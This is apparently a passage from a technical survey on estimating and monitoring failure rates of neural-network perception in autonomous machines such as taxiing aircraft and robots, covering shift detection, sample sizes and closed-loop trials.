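A monitor can check some conditions while the machine is running. If a light sensor shows that the taxiway is dark, the system can use the risk computed for dark conditions or stay parked. This restores the guarantee only for conditions engineers have already measured.

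In unknown conditions, the monitor has to rely on indirect signs, such as a rise in the rejection rate. The taxiing guard normally rejects 17.9 percent of images. If rejections were independent, more than 30 in a batch of 100 images would occur only about once in 1,000 batches, so a count that high would suggest that something has changed. But if rejections come in runs, false alarms will be much more common. Some shifts also make labels worse without raising the rejection rate. In the tests by Schäfers and colleagues, the classifier at the junction was often confident and wrong on noisy images.

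Measuring the error rate itself requires knowing the true state. Suppose a laser scanner later reveals which obstacles the robot missed. The robot would then need to encounter about 70 obstacles to distinguish a miss rate of 20 percent from one of 10 percent, with 80 percent power and a 5 percent false-alarm rate. In an aisle that is blocked a quarter of the time, that means about 280 looks, and the robot would operate at the higher miss rate throughout. Fan and Lin's robot updates its table in a similar way, which helps with slow changes but not sudden ones.

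Li and colleagues point out in their survey that a monitor built with conformal prediction has an additional weakness, because its confidence level assumes that the data haven't shifted. If they have, the monitor may still raise the alarm, but its stated error rate no longer applies. Monitoring can limit how long the machine operates in conditions its model doesn't cover, as long as a safe fallback is available, but it can't provide the probability of safety in those conditions without new labelled data.

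### Comparing predictions with closed-loop trials

The most convincing evidence would come from predicting a failure rate from a table and comparing it with the rate in trials of the whole machine. The few such comparisons were made in simulators. The agent with the noisy target succeeded in all of its unshifted trials, which is consistent with the predicted minimum success rate of 58 percent but also shows how loose that minimum is. In the CARLA braking tests by Cleaveland and colleagues, only the widened ranges contained the observed rate for every bin width. The DeepDECS robot's results matched the predictions on long journeys in the same simulator that had produced its test data.

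None of these trials tests whether results from a simulator or a stored dataset carry over to a real machine. Păsăreanu and colleagues leave even hardware simulations to future work. Piazzoni and colleagues say that properly validating an error model fitted to real data would require physical testing. Checking that the model's errors have the same size and distribution as the real system's is easier, but they consider it less effective.

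A small trial can be useful if the competing predictions are far apart. For a plane that starts centred and straight, the taxiing models predict a failure probability of 0.55 over 40 steps in the dark, or 0.31 if the light is redrawn at every step. About 50 trips in the dark would usually be enough to tell these apart. The trials should record the true state and the network's output at every step, because the model of the plane's motion is also crude and could cause a wrong prediction. However, confirming a failure rate of one in a million would take about 3 million trips without a failure.

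Independence between frames is much easier to test. Two consecutive pictures both fail 3.2 percent of the time if the guard's failures are independent, and 17.9 percent of the time if the cause of a failure always persists. In 200 pairs of consecutive pictures, with each pair taken at a different place and time, that would mean about 6 double failures or about 36. The pictures would not need labels, because the guard's result doesn't depend on the true state.
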